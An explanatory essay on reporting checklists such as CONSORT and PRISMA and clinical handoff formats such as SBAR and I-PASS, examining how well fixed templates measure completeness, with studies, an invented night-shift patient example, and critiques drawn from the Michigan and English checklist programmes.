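# Reporting checklists and structured handoff formats as tests of completeness, and their use on AI-written text

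## What the checklists and handoff formats require

A reporting checklist or structured handoff format sets out in advance what a document must contain. Medical journals use reporting checklists for research papers. CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials) covers randomised trials, and PRISMA (Preferred Reporting Items for Systematic reviews and Meta-Analyses) covers systematic reviews, which gather and assess the studies on one question. Hospitals use structured formats for the handoff (called a handover in Britain), in which one clinician transfers information about a patient, and responsibility for that patient, to another. Two widely used handoff formats, SBAR and I-PASS, are named after the initials of their parts. Checklists and handoff formats are both templates, meaning fixed sets of named items or slots to fill. Researchers have also begun to check the output of large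 language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from text and can write summaries, against such templates.

A simulation at the University Hospitals of Geneva illustrates what a template can catch. *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* (Huber, Moyano and Blondon, 2024) examined recordings of thirty internists who took over patients on a Friday evening, dealt with nurses' phone calls, and then handed six patients on to a colleague. Only two of the thirty had been trained in handoffs. Three senior doctors agreed on what each handoff should contain. For one of the eight simulated patients, their list included a warning about what might go wrong and what to do then, but only 27% of the handoffs of that patient contained any such warning. A form with a line for contingency plans would have exposed the omission, which goes unnoticed in free speech. Across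 all patients, 54% of the handoffs had no contingency information, though that figure overstates the fault because the senior doctors listed none for three of the eight cases.

### Terms, and one calculation

An inclusion criterion is a rule, set before the text is written, about what the text must contain, such as "every handoff gives a contingency plan." An omission is harmful if it leads, or could lead, to a wrong decision or an injury. The two only partly overlap. For example, a doctor who writes no contingency plan for a patient about to go home breaks the rule but probably hurts nobody. A doctor can also follow every rule on the form and still leave out a fact that the night shift needs.

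A required item is present if something is written under it, and adequate if what is written is true, specific and enough to act on. For example, "Call if worse" under the contingency plans heading is present, but it is adequate only if the reader can tell what "worse" would look like in this patient and whom to call.

Completeness is the share of the required or important content that a text includes, and relevance is the share of the text's content that its reader needs. Huber and colleagues measured both against the senior doctors' list. On average, the internists passed on 51.9% of the elements on the list (range 16% to 68%), and only 37.2% of what they passed on was on it. The list reflects the judgement of three people, and Huber and colleagues cite earlier work in which individual experts' responses differed from the group consensus by 59%, so the percentages would be different with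 another panel.

"Required or important" hides a choice, and a small calculation brings it out. Suppose that twelve facts matter in a case and that the template lists eight of them. Let *T* be the eight facts on the template, *M* the twelve that matter, and *X* the facts in the text. Then:

- completeness against the template = |*X* ∩ *T*| / |*T*|
- completeness against what matters = |*X* ∩ *M*| / |*M*|
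- relevance = |*X* ∩ *M*| / |*X*|

A text that contains only the eight facts listed in the template scores 8/8, or 100%, against the template. It scores 8/12, or 67%, against the twelve facts its reader needs. Its relevance is also 100%, so two of the three scores are perfect even though the text omits a third of what its reader needs.

Suppose a second text omits two of the listed facts but includes all four unlisted ones. It scores 6/8, or 75%, against the template and 10/12, or 83%, against the twelve facts the reader needs. An auditor using only the template would rank it below the first text, although the reader would find it more complete.

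The fractions count every fact equally, but facts about a patient are seldom equally important. If the patient dies because of one of the four unlisted facts, 67% makes the text look better than it is. The example also assumes that everything on the template matters, which isn't always true. In Geneva, the senior doctors put nothing under "illness severity" for four of the eight patients. If the form required an entry there, the writer would have to add a line that, in those doctors' judgment, the reader didn't need.

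### CONSORT

CONSORT is a reporting guideline, a checklist of the minimum that a paper on a randomised trial should contain. It grew out of two 1994 initiatives, SORT (Standardised Reporting of Trials) and the Asilomar initiative. The first version came out in 1996, and revisions followed in 2001 and 2010. The project's executive group and the thirty experts it invited to a consensus meeting wrote the current version, *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025).

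They started from the 2010 checklist, searched the literature for complaints and suggestions, and collected recommendations from the leaders of several CONSORT extensions, which are supplementary checklists for particular designs or topics such as harms. They then put the candidate changes to 317 people in a Delphi survey, a questionnaire that the same respondents answer over several rounds. The third round had 290 respondents. Respondents used a five-point scale to rate how far they agreed with including each item. Of the first-round respondents, 198 were statisticians, methodologists or epidemiologists, 58 were clinicians and 17 were patient representatives, with some people in more than one role. The thirty experts discussed the results online over two days in March 2023. Where opinions differed, the organisers ran anonymous polls, but these were advisory and no fixed majority was needed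 for a decision. The executive group settled the wording in Oxford the following month and sent the draft back to the participants to check.

The list has a good deal of evidence behind it, but it is still a negotiated judgement about what belongs in a paper. Most of the people who negotiated it appraise trials for a living, which probably explains why so much of the list concerns method.

The checklist has 30 items, several of them in parts, and comes with a diagram that tracks participants from enrolment through allocation and follow-up to analysis. Most items fit on one line. Item 1a reads "Identification as a randomised trial". Item 17a covers "Who generated the random allocation sequence and the method used". Item 19 covers whether the staff who enrolled patients could see that sequence. A recruiter who knows that the next patient will get the placebo can hold back a patient he wants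 treated, and readers can't judge that risk if the paper doesn't report whether recruiters could see the sequence. Hopewell and colleagues open their article with the statistician Douglas Altman's statement that readers "should not have to infer what was probably done".

The 2025 revision of CONSORT added seven items, rewrote three and dropped one. The dropped item, on how far the findings generalise, is now part of the item on limitations. The additions include how the trial assessed harms (item 15), how the analysis handled missing data (21c) and what other care patients received during the trial (24b). The 2010 list had no separate items for these three, so a paper that met every item on that list could still be incomplete under the 2025 version. A CONSORT completeness score therefore means little unless it is reported with the version used.

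Hopewell and colleagues set three limits on the use of the checklist. Its items are the "minimum content" of a trial report, and authors may add whatever else they consider important or useful for replication. The items may appear anywhere in the article. The checklist is also not meant for assessing quality. If a team reports that it kept its allocation sequence in an open drawer, it has satisfied the item on allocation concealment, so the report is complete on that point even though the trial is weak.

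Authors show their compliance on a form. CONSORT's fillable checklist has a column headed "Reported on page no.", where the author enters a page number for each item. The number records that the item is present, but not whether the passage is clear, correct or detailed enough. Some items do specify how much detail is adequate. Item 13, for example, calls for a description of the intervention "with sufficient details to allow replication". The 2025 group also issued an expanded checklist that breaks every item into its critical elements, so that authors and reviewers can look for each one.

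### PRISMA

PRISMA does for systematic reviews roughly what CONSORT does for trials. According to PRISMA's own history, an international group issued its predecessor, QUOROM (Quality of Reporting of Meta-analyses), in 1999. A meta-analysis statistically pools the results of several studies, and QUOROM covered only meta-analyses of randomised trials. A 2009 revision changed the name to PRISMA. *The PRISMA 2020 statement* (Page, McKenzie and colleagues, 2021), published in March 2021, replaces the 2009 version.

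The procedure resembled CONSORT's on a smaller scale. Page and colleagues identified which of the 2009 items authors most often reported incompletely, and drew possible changes from 60 guidance documents. They asked 220 methodologists and journal editors whether to keep, modify or remove each item, and 110 replied. Twenty-one people then met for two days in Edinburgh in September 2018, and a first draft and five revisions circulated among the co-authors over the next two years. Near the end, the group invited 22 working reviewers to comment on layout and terminology, and 15 did.

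PRISMA 2020 has 27 items in seven sections, a flow diagram for the search and selection of studies, and a separate 12-item checklist for abstracts. Item 1 is "Identify the report as a systematic review." Item 7 begins "Present the full search strategies for all databases, registers and websites", whereas the 2009 version required the strategy for only one database. Item 16b requires authors to cite studies that might appear to qualify but were excluded, and to explain why. Like CONSORT's developers, Page and colleagues warn against using the checklist to judge how well a review was done.

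*Preferred reporting items for systematic reviews and meta-analyses*, the 2009 statement, says that the PRISMA group kept or added "only items deemed essential" and that authors should include some other, desirable items where relevant. One of its examples is a description of changes in procedure. The 2020 version gives amendments to the protocol their own item, 24c. Content of this kind was discretionary for eleven years before it became a requirement, though it was presumably about as useful to readers throughout.

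The main statement, PRISMA 2020, has not been revised. Moher, Page and colleagues (2026), writing as members of the PRISMA Executive, still named it as the main statement in *PRISMA-trAIce* in August 2026. They were objecting to a checklist for reporting the use of AI in systematic reviews, whose developers had used the PRISMA name without endorsement. PRISMA adds new requirements through extensions, and in 2026 it published one for reviews of interventions in children and adolescents. The EQUATOR Network, which promotes reporting guidelines, lists more in preparation in its register *Reporting guidelines under development for systematic reviews*, including extensions for rapid reviews and reviews of prevalence.

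### SBAR and I-PASS

Handoff formats are short because a handoff takes minutes and has one listener, who may have to act on it overnight, whereas a trial report is written over months for unknown readers. *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a review by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), identified twelve handoff formats, of which SBAR and I-PASS have the most evidence behind them. The review rates the certainty of the evidence that they improve patients' outcomes as low for SBAR and moderate for I-PASS.

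SBAR stands for situation, background, assessment, recommendation. By the usual account, hospitals borrowed it from the US Navy. Users differ on what belongs under each word. *Structured patient handover in high-risk areas*, a German article, gives one version. "Situation" covers the patient's name, age, sex and current state, with a flag if that state is critical. "Background" covers relevant history, medication, risk factors and allergies, and "assessment" covers the speaker's own objective findings. "Recommendation" covers the planned care, possible complications and the speaker's subjective view of how things will go. The article treats this separation of objective from subjective content as an important part of the structure.

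Others adapt the prompts to their own wards. *Patient safety in elderly hip fracture patients*, which sets out the design of a randomised trial, describes a laminated pocket card that the researchers would adapt with the participating wards to cover the topics relevant there. The card starts with an instruction to identify oneself, before the S. AHRQ also notes variants with extra letters, such as ISBAR and SBARR. Two hospitals that both use SBAR may therefore share the four headings but few of the prompts under them.

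I-PASS has clearer origins. Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2012) introduced it in *I-pass, a mnemonic to standardize verbal handoffs*, published in *Pediatrics*. According to Physician's Weekly, the format grew out of a single-institution study in which Starmer's team tried a bundle of changes to how residents (doctors in specialist training) handed over at shift change. The group then built a stronger bundle around the new mnemonic, with simulation exercises, observation of real handoffs, and training for senior staff. For the printed version, it surveyed the contents of existing handoff documents at nine paediatric training programmes so that an expert panel could recommend which elements to include. This survey was a narrower base than CONSORT's survey of 317 people, but it was closer to the people who would use the form.

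The five parts are these:

- Illness severity: AHRQ's *Tool: I-PASS* offers three grades, stable, "watcher" and unstable. A watcher is a patient who is not unstable yet but whom the clinician is uneasy about.
- Patient summary: a summary statement, the events that led to admission, the course in hospital, the current assessment and the plan.
- Action list: what the receiver has to do.
- Situation awareness and contingency plans: what might happen, and what to do if it does.
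- Synthesis by receiver: the receiver repeats the essentials in his or her own words and asks questions.

The receiver has to do the last part, so the sender cannot fill it in beforehand. It also seems to be the part people are least inclined to do unprompted. All thirty internists in Geneva asked questions when they took over their patients, but only one summarised what he or she had heard, and for only one patient.

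### Room outside the list and room inside a slot

CONSORT and I-PASS both leave room for information that no item names, but in different places. CONSORT leaves it outside the list. Its makers describe the checklist as a minimum, and an author with more to report adds a paragraph. A score of 100% therefore shows only that the paper meets that minimum.

I-PASS leaves clinicians to decide most of what goes in each slot. "Patient summary" can include a diagnosis, a drug, a quarrel with the family or the fact that the patient is deaf in one ear. When Huber and colleagues sorted the senior doctors' essential content by I-PASS category, 72% of it fell under patient summary, against 17% for the action list, 9% for contingency and 2% for illness severity. They think the imbalance is deliberate, because giving the small categories their own slots reminds clinicians of things they often forget. That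 is a good reason for the design, but it makes the format hard to use as a test, since a tick against "patient summary" shows almost nothing about which essential details were included. Patient summary opened 97% of the Geneva handoffs, so the slot was almost never empty, yet the same handoffs lacked nearly half of the essential content.

A CONSORT item like 17a is narrower. It contains one question with two parts, and a reader can usually find the answer in a sentence or establish that it is missing. The two kinds of template differ in degree, though, because CONSORT also has broad items. An author can fill in item 27, "All harms or unintended events in each group", and still leave out an event that no reader of the paper could know about. Some handoff formats, in turn, have narrower slots than I-PASS. One on AHRQ's list, which spells HANDOFFS, has separate slots for allergies and do-not-resuscitate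 (DNR) orders, and another, SIGNOUT?, opens with "sick or DNR". In SBAR an allergy is one of several things under "background", and in I-PASS it has to be included in the summary. Narrow slots make a gap visible but lengthen the form, so whoever designs a template has to choose which facts should have their own slots.

### A patient on the night shift

This example of the format uses an invented patient, Ines Haller. She is 71 and has been on a general medical ward since yesterday with pneumonia. She also has chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting narrowing of the airways, so too much oxygen is dangerous for her, as well as too little. At eight in the evening, Dr Weiss hands her over to Dr Pereira, who has never met her.

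| I-PASS slot | Entry |
|---|---|
| Illness severity | Watcher. |
| Patient summary | 71-year-old woman with COPD and atrial fibrillation. Came in yesterday with pneumonia after three days of fever and cough. On intravenous levofloxacin, because penicillin once caused anaphylaxis. Oxygen need rose this afternoon from 2 to 4 litres a minute; target saturation 88–92%. Plan: continue the antibiotic, repeat the chest X-ray tomorrow. |
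| Action list | Check potassium at 22:00 (3.1 mmol/L at 16:00, replacement running). See her at midnight and record breathing rate and saturation. |
| Situation awareness and contingency plans | She may tire overnight. If 4 litres a minute no longer keeps her at 88%, or if she becomes drowsy, take an arterial blood gas and call intensive care. |
| Synthesis by receiver | Dr Pereira: "A watcher with pneumonia and COPD. Potassium at ten, I see her at midnight, and if she needs more oxygen or gets sleepy I take a gas and call intensive care." |

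By most standards this is a good handoff. Every slot has a specific entry. The contingency plan, for example, gives a threshold, a sign to watch for, a test and a service to call. If Dr Weiss had written "COPD, may deteriorate, call if worse", the slot would still have been filled, but Dr Pereira would have known much less. *Emergency Department to Inpatient Care Transition*, a 2026 review of handovers from emergency departments, similarly attributes part of the effect of SBAR to whether clinicians use it to convey "actionable uncertainty" or only to complete a form.

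The table is missing one fact. At 4 p.m. Mrs Haller told a nurse that she did not want a breathing tube, whatever happened. The nurse told Dr Weiss, who planned to discuss it with her and her son in the morning. She has signed nothing, so the record contains no order. I-PASS has no slot for a patient's wishes about treatment. Dr Weiss could have added hers to the summary, but nothing on the form prompted it, and Dr Pereira could only repeat what he had heard in his synthesis. If Mrs Haller becomes drowsy at 3 a.m., he will follow the plan and call intensive care, and the team may intubate her when she can no longer object.

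## The case for naming required items in advance

The idea of giving writers a list is older than CONSORT. Moher, Hopewell and colleagues (2010), in *CONSORT 2010 Explanation and Elaboration*, quote an earlier suggestion by DerSimonian and colleagues that journal editors should tell authors which items they expect a trial report to contain. Altman (1996), in *Better reporting of randomised controlled trials*, wrote that authors have a duty to give readers enough information to know how the trial was performed. Schulz, Altman and Moher (2010), in *CONSORT 2010 Statement*, still said that assessments of trials fail because authors "neglect to provide lucid and complete descriptions".

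According to Harvard Medical School, I-PASS began about fifteen years ago, when the paediatricians Christopher Landrigan and Amy Starmer noticed that residents learned standard templates for taking a history and presenting a case on rounds, but had almost nothing of the kind for shift changes. Both now hold equity in a company that sells I-PASS training and software to hospitals, and the company also pays them for their work. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, also stresses better communication among staff in its national safety goals, according to *Effect of a Multispecialty Faculty Handoff Initiative on Safety Culture and Handoff Quality*.

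Four arguments support the use of templates:

1. Writers know too much about a case to judge what a reader lacks. A list drawn up beforehand doesn't depend on that judgement. So the list should set the minimum.
2. Hardly anyone notices a missing sentence in free text, but an empty line under a printed heading is easy to see. So naming an item makes its omission easier to catch while someone can still put it right.
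3. Readers find a fact faster, and miss it sooner, if every document has it in the same place. Writers who have never met will only use the same order if someone has fixed it in advance. So a template should fix the order as well as the content.
4. To check a document against everything that mattered in a case, an auditor has to know the case. To check it against a fixed list, the auditor only has to know the list. So a hospital or a journal that uses a fixed list can check far more documents.

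### What senders think they got across

The most direct evidence that senders misjudge receivers comes from a children's hospital in Chicago. In *Interns overestimate the effectiveness of their hand-off communication* (2010), Chang, Arora and colleagues studied interns (first-year residents) on the general paediatrics team. Every day at 11:30, the intern finishing a 30-hour shift handed patients over to the intern on call that night. The conditions were unusually good, since the interns had their own room and a fixed time, senior residents sat in, and the receiver also got a written handoff. Arora explains in *Informational Packet on Handoff Work* that the team chose this programme because its handoffs already reflected best practice.

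Straight after the handoff, interviewers told the sender that they would later ask the receiver to list what he or she had heard about each patient, most important item first, with the reasons. They asked the sender to guess the receiver's answer. The receiver gave the actual answer at one o'clock, after a lunchtime conference. Both could consult the written handoff during the interview. The researchers then matched the two lists by meaning for 72 patients.

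Senders expected receivers to mention 2.6 items per patient, and receivers mentioned 1.6. For 60% of patients, the item the sender expected at the top of the receiver's list was not at the top, including 40% for whom it was not on the list. UChicago Medicine's *Communication often fumbled during patient hand-offs in hospital* (2010) and Today's Hospitalist's *Problems with handoffs* both give 60% as the share of cases in which the most important information was not conveyed. The 40% figure is a better measure of that, because for the remaining 20% of patients the receiver did mention the item, but lower on the list.

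Receivers also failed to mention the reason a sender had given for an item 60% of the time, and sometimes gave a different one. One sender expected the receiver to know that "follow-up with case manager" meant checking that the case manager had talked to the patient's own doctor. The receiver thought it meant making sure that nothing was holding up the discharge. Neither side seems to have noticed such failures. Receivers rated how well the handoff had prepared them at 8.8 out of 10, and senders had guessed 8.0. The interns did not get better at handoffs over the year.

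Chang and colleagues explain the gap with findings from the psychology of communication. Speakers know what they mean, so what they say sounds clear to them. They also convey new information less well to people who share much of their knowledge, because they overestimate what those people already know. Family medicine interns on rotation from other hospitals seem to be an exception to the second finding. They presumably shared less knowledge with their colleagues, yet they were much less likely to convey the most important item (odds ratio 0.16, 95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.75). Perhaps they didn't know what a paediatric colleague would look for, and a printed list might have helped them.

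The study supports the premise that senders are poor judges of what they have conveyed, but it gives weaker support to the conclusion about lists. It compares what the sender expected with what the receiver reported, so it can't distinguish points the sender left out from points the receiver heard and forgot. A named slot helps only with omissions. For forgotten points, the synthesis by the receiver is the more promising part of I-PASS.

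The type of information also mattered. Tasks got across 65% of the time and if-then advice 69%, but background knowledge only 38%. I-PASS has separate slots for tasks and if-then advice, which fits these results. Chang and colleagues conclude that interns should leave out unnecessary background that a colleague is unlikely to remember. A template with many more headings would make that harder.

### Silence in trial reports

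Trial reports also leave out things their authors know. *An observational study found that authors of randomized controlled trials frequently use ...* drew on published trial reports and further data from 98 of their authors. In 55% of the 98 reports, nothing indicated whether the team had concealed the allocation sequence. When contacted, 96% of those teams said that they had. Among the teams that had not reported whether patients knew which treatment they were getting, only 20% had kept it from them. A reader who assumes that an unreported safeguard was missing will therefore usually be wrong about concealment and usually right about the blinding of patients. If the paper states what was done on each point, as CONSORT requires, readers don't have to guess.

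The authors were describing their own trials and may have overstated their quality. *Bad reporting does not mean bad methods for randomised trials* (Soares, Daniels and colleagues, 2004) compared published papers with the protocols written before the trials began. It covered 56 trials by a single body, the Radiation Therapy Oncology Group. All of the trials had adequate concealment, but only 42% of the papers reported it.

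*Comparison of descriptions of allocation concealment in trial protocols and the published reports* found that, of 83 publications that left concealment unclear even by loose criteria, 40% had a protocol that described adequate concealment and 59% had a protocol that was just as unclear. In the larger group, the researchers may never have decided how to conceal allocation, so they may have had nothing to report. A checklist item can still help in such cases, but only if the team sees it while planning the trial. Hopewell and colleagues say that CONSORT, although it gives no advice on design, can draw researchers' attention to key issues at that stage.

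### Blanks, order and audits

At one paediatric training programme, chief residents observed 38 handoffs, all in the I-PASS format. According to *Improving Patient Handoffs and Transitions in Care Among Residents*, 12 of them lacked contingency planning. The observers could count these omissions because I-PASS names contingency planning as an item, but naming it did not ensure that residents included it. Someone has to listen for omissions in a spoken handoff, whereas a blank on a written form stays visible until it is filled in. The chief residents also recorded incorrect information in 10 handoffs, which a check for missing items would not detect.

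Some doctors who work with handoffs want such lists. One trainee quoted in *Patient handoffs and multi-specialty trainee perspectives across an institution* recalled a handoff that left out the patient's code status, which tells staff whether to attempt resuscitation. Confusion followed when the patient became unstable overnight. Another trainee wanted "a list of all pertinent information" and complained that many people dismiss teaching about handoffs because they think handoffs are intuitive. Code status seems too obvious to forget, and like Mrs Haller's refusal, it has no slot of its own in I-PASS.

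The argument based on a shared order applies mainly to handoffs. Landrigan calls I-PASS "a universal language for handoffs", and *One chance to get it right*, on handovers at the end of life, describes one of its aims as a "shared mental model", meaning that everyone involved in a patient's care has the same picture of the patient. The shared order covers only the headings, though. Harvard Medical School expects that intensive care nurses and orthopaedic surgeons may need different elements in the patient summary.

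Two people can use the same headings and still have different priorities. Nurses interviewed for *Potential uses of AI for perioperative nursing handoffs* often said the handoffs they received dwelt on details they found irrelevant or could not understand. They liked handoffs that focused on problems and what to expect.

CONSORT makes less use of a fixed order, except in the item on identifying a report as a randomised trial. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) tells authors to put the word "randomised" in the title, because database indexers might otherwise not classify the report as a randomised trial, and someone searching for trials could then miss it.

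A fixed list lets auditors review many documents without an expert panel for each case. Scoring in the Geneva simulation depended on a panel of three senior doctors. The I-PASS team, which reviewed 1,620 written handoff documents for its study of 32 hospitals, could hardly have convened one for every patient. Journals benefit in the same way, since an editorial assistant who knows nothing about kidney disease can take the completed CONSORT form for a kidney trial and look up the pages it lists.

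That check can show that an item is present but not that it is adequate. Hopewell and colleagues say it isn't clear whether better reporting under CONSORT goes beyond "just checking more items" and makes papers more informative.

### The comparison with aviation

People who promote checklists in medicine often compare the hospital with the cockpit. Pilots are highly trained but still forget routine steps, and one forgotten step can kill everyone on board. A printed list costs almost nothing, and two pilots who met an hour ago can work through it together. Hospitals have also borrowed some of the vocabulary. Starmer describes them as increasingly focused on "high reliability", a term for how aviation and nuclear power run dangerous operations with few accidents.

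A cockpit checklist, however, covers a set of machine states that the manufacturer knows in advance. Before landing, the wheels are either down or not, and the flaps are either at the right setting or not. These states are the same for every aircraft of the type, and instruments display them. On a routine flight, *T* (the facts on the template) and *M* (the facts that matter) from the earlier calculation are nearly the same. An item that is present is also usually adequate, because "wheels down" is hard to state vaguely. Pilots rarely meet failures that no checklist covers.

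In a handoff, *T* stays the same while *M* changes from patient to patient. For the invented Mrs Haller, *M* included her refusal of a breathing tube. For the man in the next bed, it might include the sleeping tablets his wife brings him. Nobody could list all such facts in advance, and a form designed to cover them would be too long to use during a handoff.

A cockpit-style list suits some hospital tasks because whoever writes it can know beforehand what belongs on it. The medicines a patient regularly takes, for example, form a closed set, and hospitals do lose track of them. Arora and a colleague, in an article reprinted in Arora's packet, cite a study in which doctors omitted a regular medicine for more than 40% of patients at admission. Another such task is the handoff from the operating theatre to the recovery room, where Arora says staff have clear roles and one of the first jobs is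 to connect the monitors.

Shift handovers in aerospace are a closer parallel to clinical handoffs than cockpit checklists are. Chang and colleagues cite a NASA review of handovers in Mars rover operations, which found that handoffs work best when they start from "problems, hypotheses, and intent" and worse when they consist of long lists. I-PASS comes fairly close to that advice with its action list and contingency plans. A form with a separate line for every laboratory value would be much further from it. The aviation comparison is therefore a good argument for checklists of equipment and medicines, but a weaker one for long forms at shift change.

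### What the case predicts

If the four arguments are right, texts written to a template should include more of the items it names than texts written without one. The gain should be largest for things that writers know but don't think to mention, such as concealment, which 96% of the authors who didn't mention it had used. It should be smaller where writers had made no decision that they could report. The arguments don't imply that a text will contain more of the important facts that the template leaves out, and critics of templates expect it to contain fewer.

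The second prediction is fewer injuries, but only where an omission was the cause. Templates should do little about injuries that result from false information, or from a warning that the receiver heard and ignored. A rough formula shows how large the effect could be:

share of injuries prevented = *c* × *o* × *r*

Here *c* is the share of injuries in which poor communication played a decisive part, *o* is the share of those injuries that resulted from omitting an item on the template, and *r* is the share of such omissions that the template prevents. Estimates of *c* vary widely. Harvard Medical School cites the Joint Commission as saying that miscommunication contributes to about two-thirds of serious adverse events in hospitals, while Chang and colleagues cite studies with figures from 15% to 67%. If *o* and *r* were both one half, values chosen only for illustration, the template would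 prevent about 17% of injuries at the top of that range and about 4% at the bottom. At 4%, a single hospital would probably never detect the benefit, even if the template did exactly what its makers promise.

If a template prevents injuries by preventing omissions, handoffs have to become more complete before injuries can fall. Hospitals usually introduce I-PASS with training and coaching, so if injuries fell at a hospital but handoffs became no more complete, the hospital would have to look for the cause in the training or in something else that changed at the same time.

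## The case against relying on a fixed list

Critics of fixed lists make two different objections. Some accept the lists but attribute the results to training, authority and changed habits, without which they think staff simply tick boxes. Others think a list misrepresents a handoff. They argue that two clinicians have to reach a shared understanding of one patient, and that nobody can write down beforehand everything that will matter. A hospital can address the first objection by paying for training, but that won't help it foresee the facts its form leaves out.

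### What happened in Michigan

The most persuasive example in favor of medical checklists was the Keystone project, in which 103 intensive care units in Michigan tried to prevent infections from central lines, the catheters that doctors place in large veins. The units used a list of five practices: washing hands, cleaning the skin with chlorhexidine, using full barrier precautions during insertion, choosing the vein under the collarbone when possible, and removing lines the patient no longer needs. Bloodstream infections fell by up to 66% over 18 months, and the press credited the checklist.

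Two of the project's investigators, Peter Pronovost and Christine Goeschel, objected to that story in *Reality check for checklists* (2009), a *Lancet* commentary written with the sociologists Charles Bosk and Mary Dixon-Woods. It describes Keystone as a complex cultural and organisational change. They argue that such a change takes resources, a shift in power relations, reputational reasons for units to cooperate, and audit with feedback. A checklist item on barrier precautions does little good on a unit where no nurse dares to stop a senior doctor who skips the gown. *Medical Physics Practice Guideline 4.a*, which advises on safety checklists, repeats their diagnosis that people had expected a technical solution to solve a sociocultural problem.

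In *Reality Check for Checklists*, a University of Pennsylvania article about the commentary, Nichols quotes its verdict on what a simple checklist can achieve: "on its own, not much." Bosk and his co-authors also feared that managers who have handed out a checklist may think they have dealt with the problem. Penn Today's *Hospital Checklists Need a Reality Check, According to Penn Collaborative Study* gives Bosk's example of a 17-year-old girl who died in 2003 after a transplant of the wrong blood type, although there were checklists for blood type. This case shows that a checklist can fail, but we can't tell from it how many mismatches the same checks had caught.

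England then tried to repeat the Michigan result with a programme called Matching Michigan, which more than 200 intensive care units joined between 2009 and 2011. It used much the same list but was organised differently. Keystone had opened with six weeks of weekly teleconferences and brought all its units together every six months for workshops with an overnight stay. The English units went to two training events of a day or less, and the organisers gave up on teleconferences because few people attended. For *Explaining Matching Michigan* (2013), Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues spent about 910 hours observing 19 units, 17 of them in the programme. One of the 17 transformed its practices, five stepped up what they were already doing, and 11 changed little. Many staff saw the programme as one more government order.

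The infection rates complicate what looks like good evidence that a list needs support. The English units finished at 1.48 infections per 1,000 catheter days, almost the same as Michigan's 1.4, and units still waiting to join improved as fast as units already in the programme. The list wasn't new to the English units either, because the health department had made these practices policy in 2007. An earlier theory credited Keystone's success largely to peer pressure among units that met often and compared their data, but England reached a similar rate with little of that pressure. Dixon-Woods and her colleagues conclude that good practice can spread by many routes, and one route in England may have been the targets that staff resented. The English experience therefore fits the claim that a list needs support, but it doesn't establish what kind.

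A randomised trial outside Michigan found that hospitals in the Keystone programme improved faster than the general trend. But it tested the whole programme, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the list.

### What a tick records

Catchpole and Russ (2015), in *The problem with checklists*, ask how a checklist is supposed to work. It might help because of its particular items, because it gets a team talking, or because of something else introduced by the same project. How to audit it depends on the answer. If the items matter, the auditor should make sure that staff complete every one. If the talking matters, the particular items may not matter, and an auditor who counts ticks will mark down a team that had a useful discussion but missed a box. Catchpole and Russ complain that hospitals set compliance rules and penalties without knowing which explanation is true.

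When pilots of the B-17 bomber confused the levers for the flaps and the landing gear, engineers had to redesign the levers as well as write a checklist. Cockpit checklists are also built differently from hospital ones. For the Airbus A319, a single folded sheet holds 13 checklists with an average of seven tasks each. No task takes more than three words, and the sheet has no boxes to tick and no line for a signature. The central line checklist from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has 18 tasks, described in up to 22 words, and one of them is to "empower staff". A pilot can see whether a switch is off, but no one can confirm that staff are empowered by looking round a ward, so a tick beside that task doesn't show that it was done.

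Catchpole and Russ note that observers who watch checklists in use typically find lower compliance than hospitals' own audits suggest. *Surgical checklists*, a study of operating theatre staff, concluded that even staff who recognise the benefits of the checklist may not apply it rigorously, and points to workload, timing and weak support from senior colleagues. A commenter under *Checklists ain't all* (2010), a hospital blog post about the *Lancet* commentary, claimed that staff had skipped something in every organisation they had audited that used the World Health Organization's surgical checklist. The commenter thought this worse than having no checklist, because people who trust a form to remind them stop relying on memory. This is only one auditor's account, but it identifies a risk that a count of completed forms would miss.

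The complaint carries over to medical journals. An author who fills in the CONSORT page numbers an hour before submission is also ticking boxes, and by then it is too late to change how the team ran the trial. *A tool to make reporting checklists work* draws a parallel with surgery, where hospitals struggled to put the surgical checklist into practice even though evidence for it built up quickly. It cites a 2014 review of seven studies that found consistently fewer complications and deaths. Catchpole and Russ, however, cite failures in Ontario and Michigan. The mixed results could mean that the outcome depends on how a hospital introduces the list, or that the early studies were too optimistic.

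### Why a handoff may not fit a list

The other objection would apply even if every hospital supported its lists perfectly. Cohen, Hilligoss and Amaral (2012), in *A handoff is not a telegram*, argue that most efforts to improve handoffs treat them as one-way transmission. They agree that facts must arrive intact, but they argue that a handoff must also shape how the receiver will interpret later events, which requires the two clinicians to build an understanding of the patient together.

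One example is a 63-year-old man recovering from septic shock, whose blood pressure dipped overnight. The outgoing doctor suspects that treatment removed too much fluid, isn't sure whether the infection is returning, and advises antibiotics and a scan if the pressure drops again. If the doctor says only that he was "just a bit dry overnight", a checker could still mark the fluid problem as mentioned, but the night doctor would not be prepared to suspect infection. The two doctors may also agree to act if the patient gets worse but mean different things by "worse". If he is back on a low dose of drugs to raise his blood pressure, the night doctor may think he is doing well.

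Cohen and his co-authors sort the content of this handoff into background, course of the illness, tasks, uncertainty and anticipated events. I-PASS has an obvious place for all of these except uncertainty, which can be conveyed only by the grade "watcher" or by whatever the sender chooses to add. A precise contingency plan, like the 88% threshold that Dr Weiss set for Mrs Haller, would also prevent much of the confusion over "worse". In this example, a well-used template works better than its critics acknowledge.

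Their point about questions is harder to answer. A receiver who asks "What was that sat level?" may have missed the number in the noise, or may be puzzled because a patient who sounds this ill would normally be on a ventilator by now. In the second case, the question brings out a doubt that neither the sender nor the receiver had planned to discuss. Nobody designing a form could have predicted that doubt, because it depends on what this receiver already believes. In the terms of the earlier calculation, *M*, the set of facts that matter, depends on the receiver as well as the patient, so adding items to *T*, the template, won't make the two sets match.

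Ambe, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Handover as Craft, Not Checklist*, report much the same from two years of fieldwork with a large emergency department. Ambulance crews need to describe a case differently at triage and at the bedside, and a referral to another department needs yet another account. An experienced clinician can also condense a case in ways a novice can't safely. Ambe and colleagues extend the warning to AI tools. They think hospitals should judge these tools by whether they help keep care safe rather than by how clean the records look.

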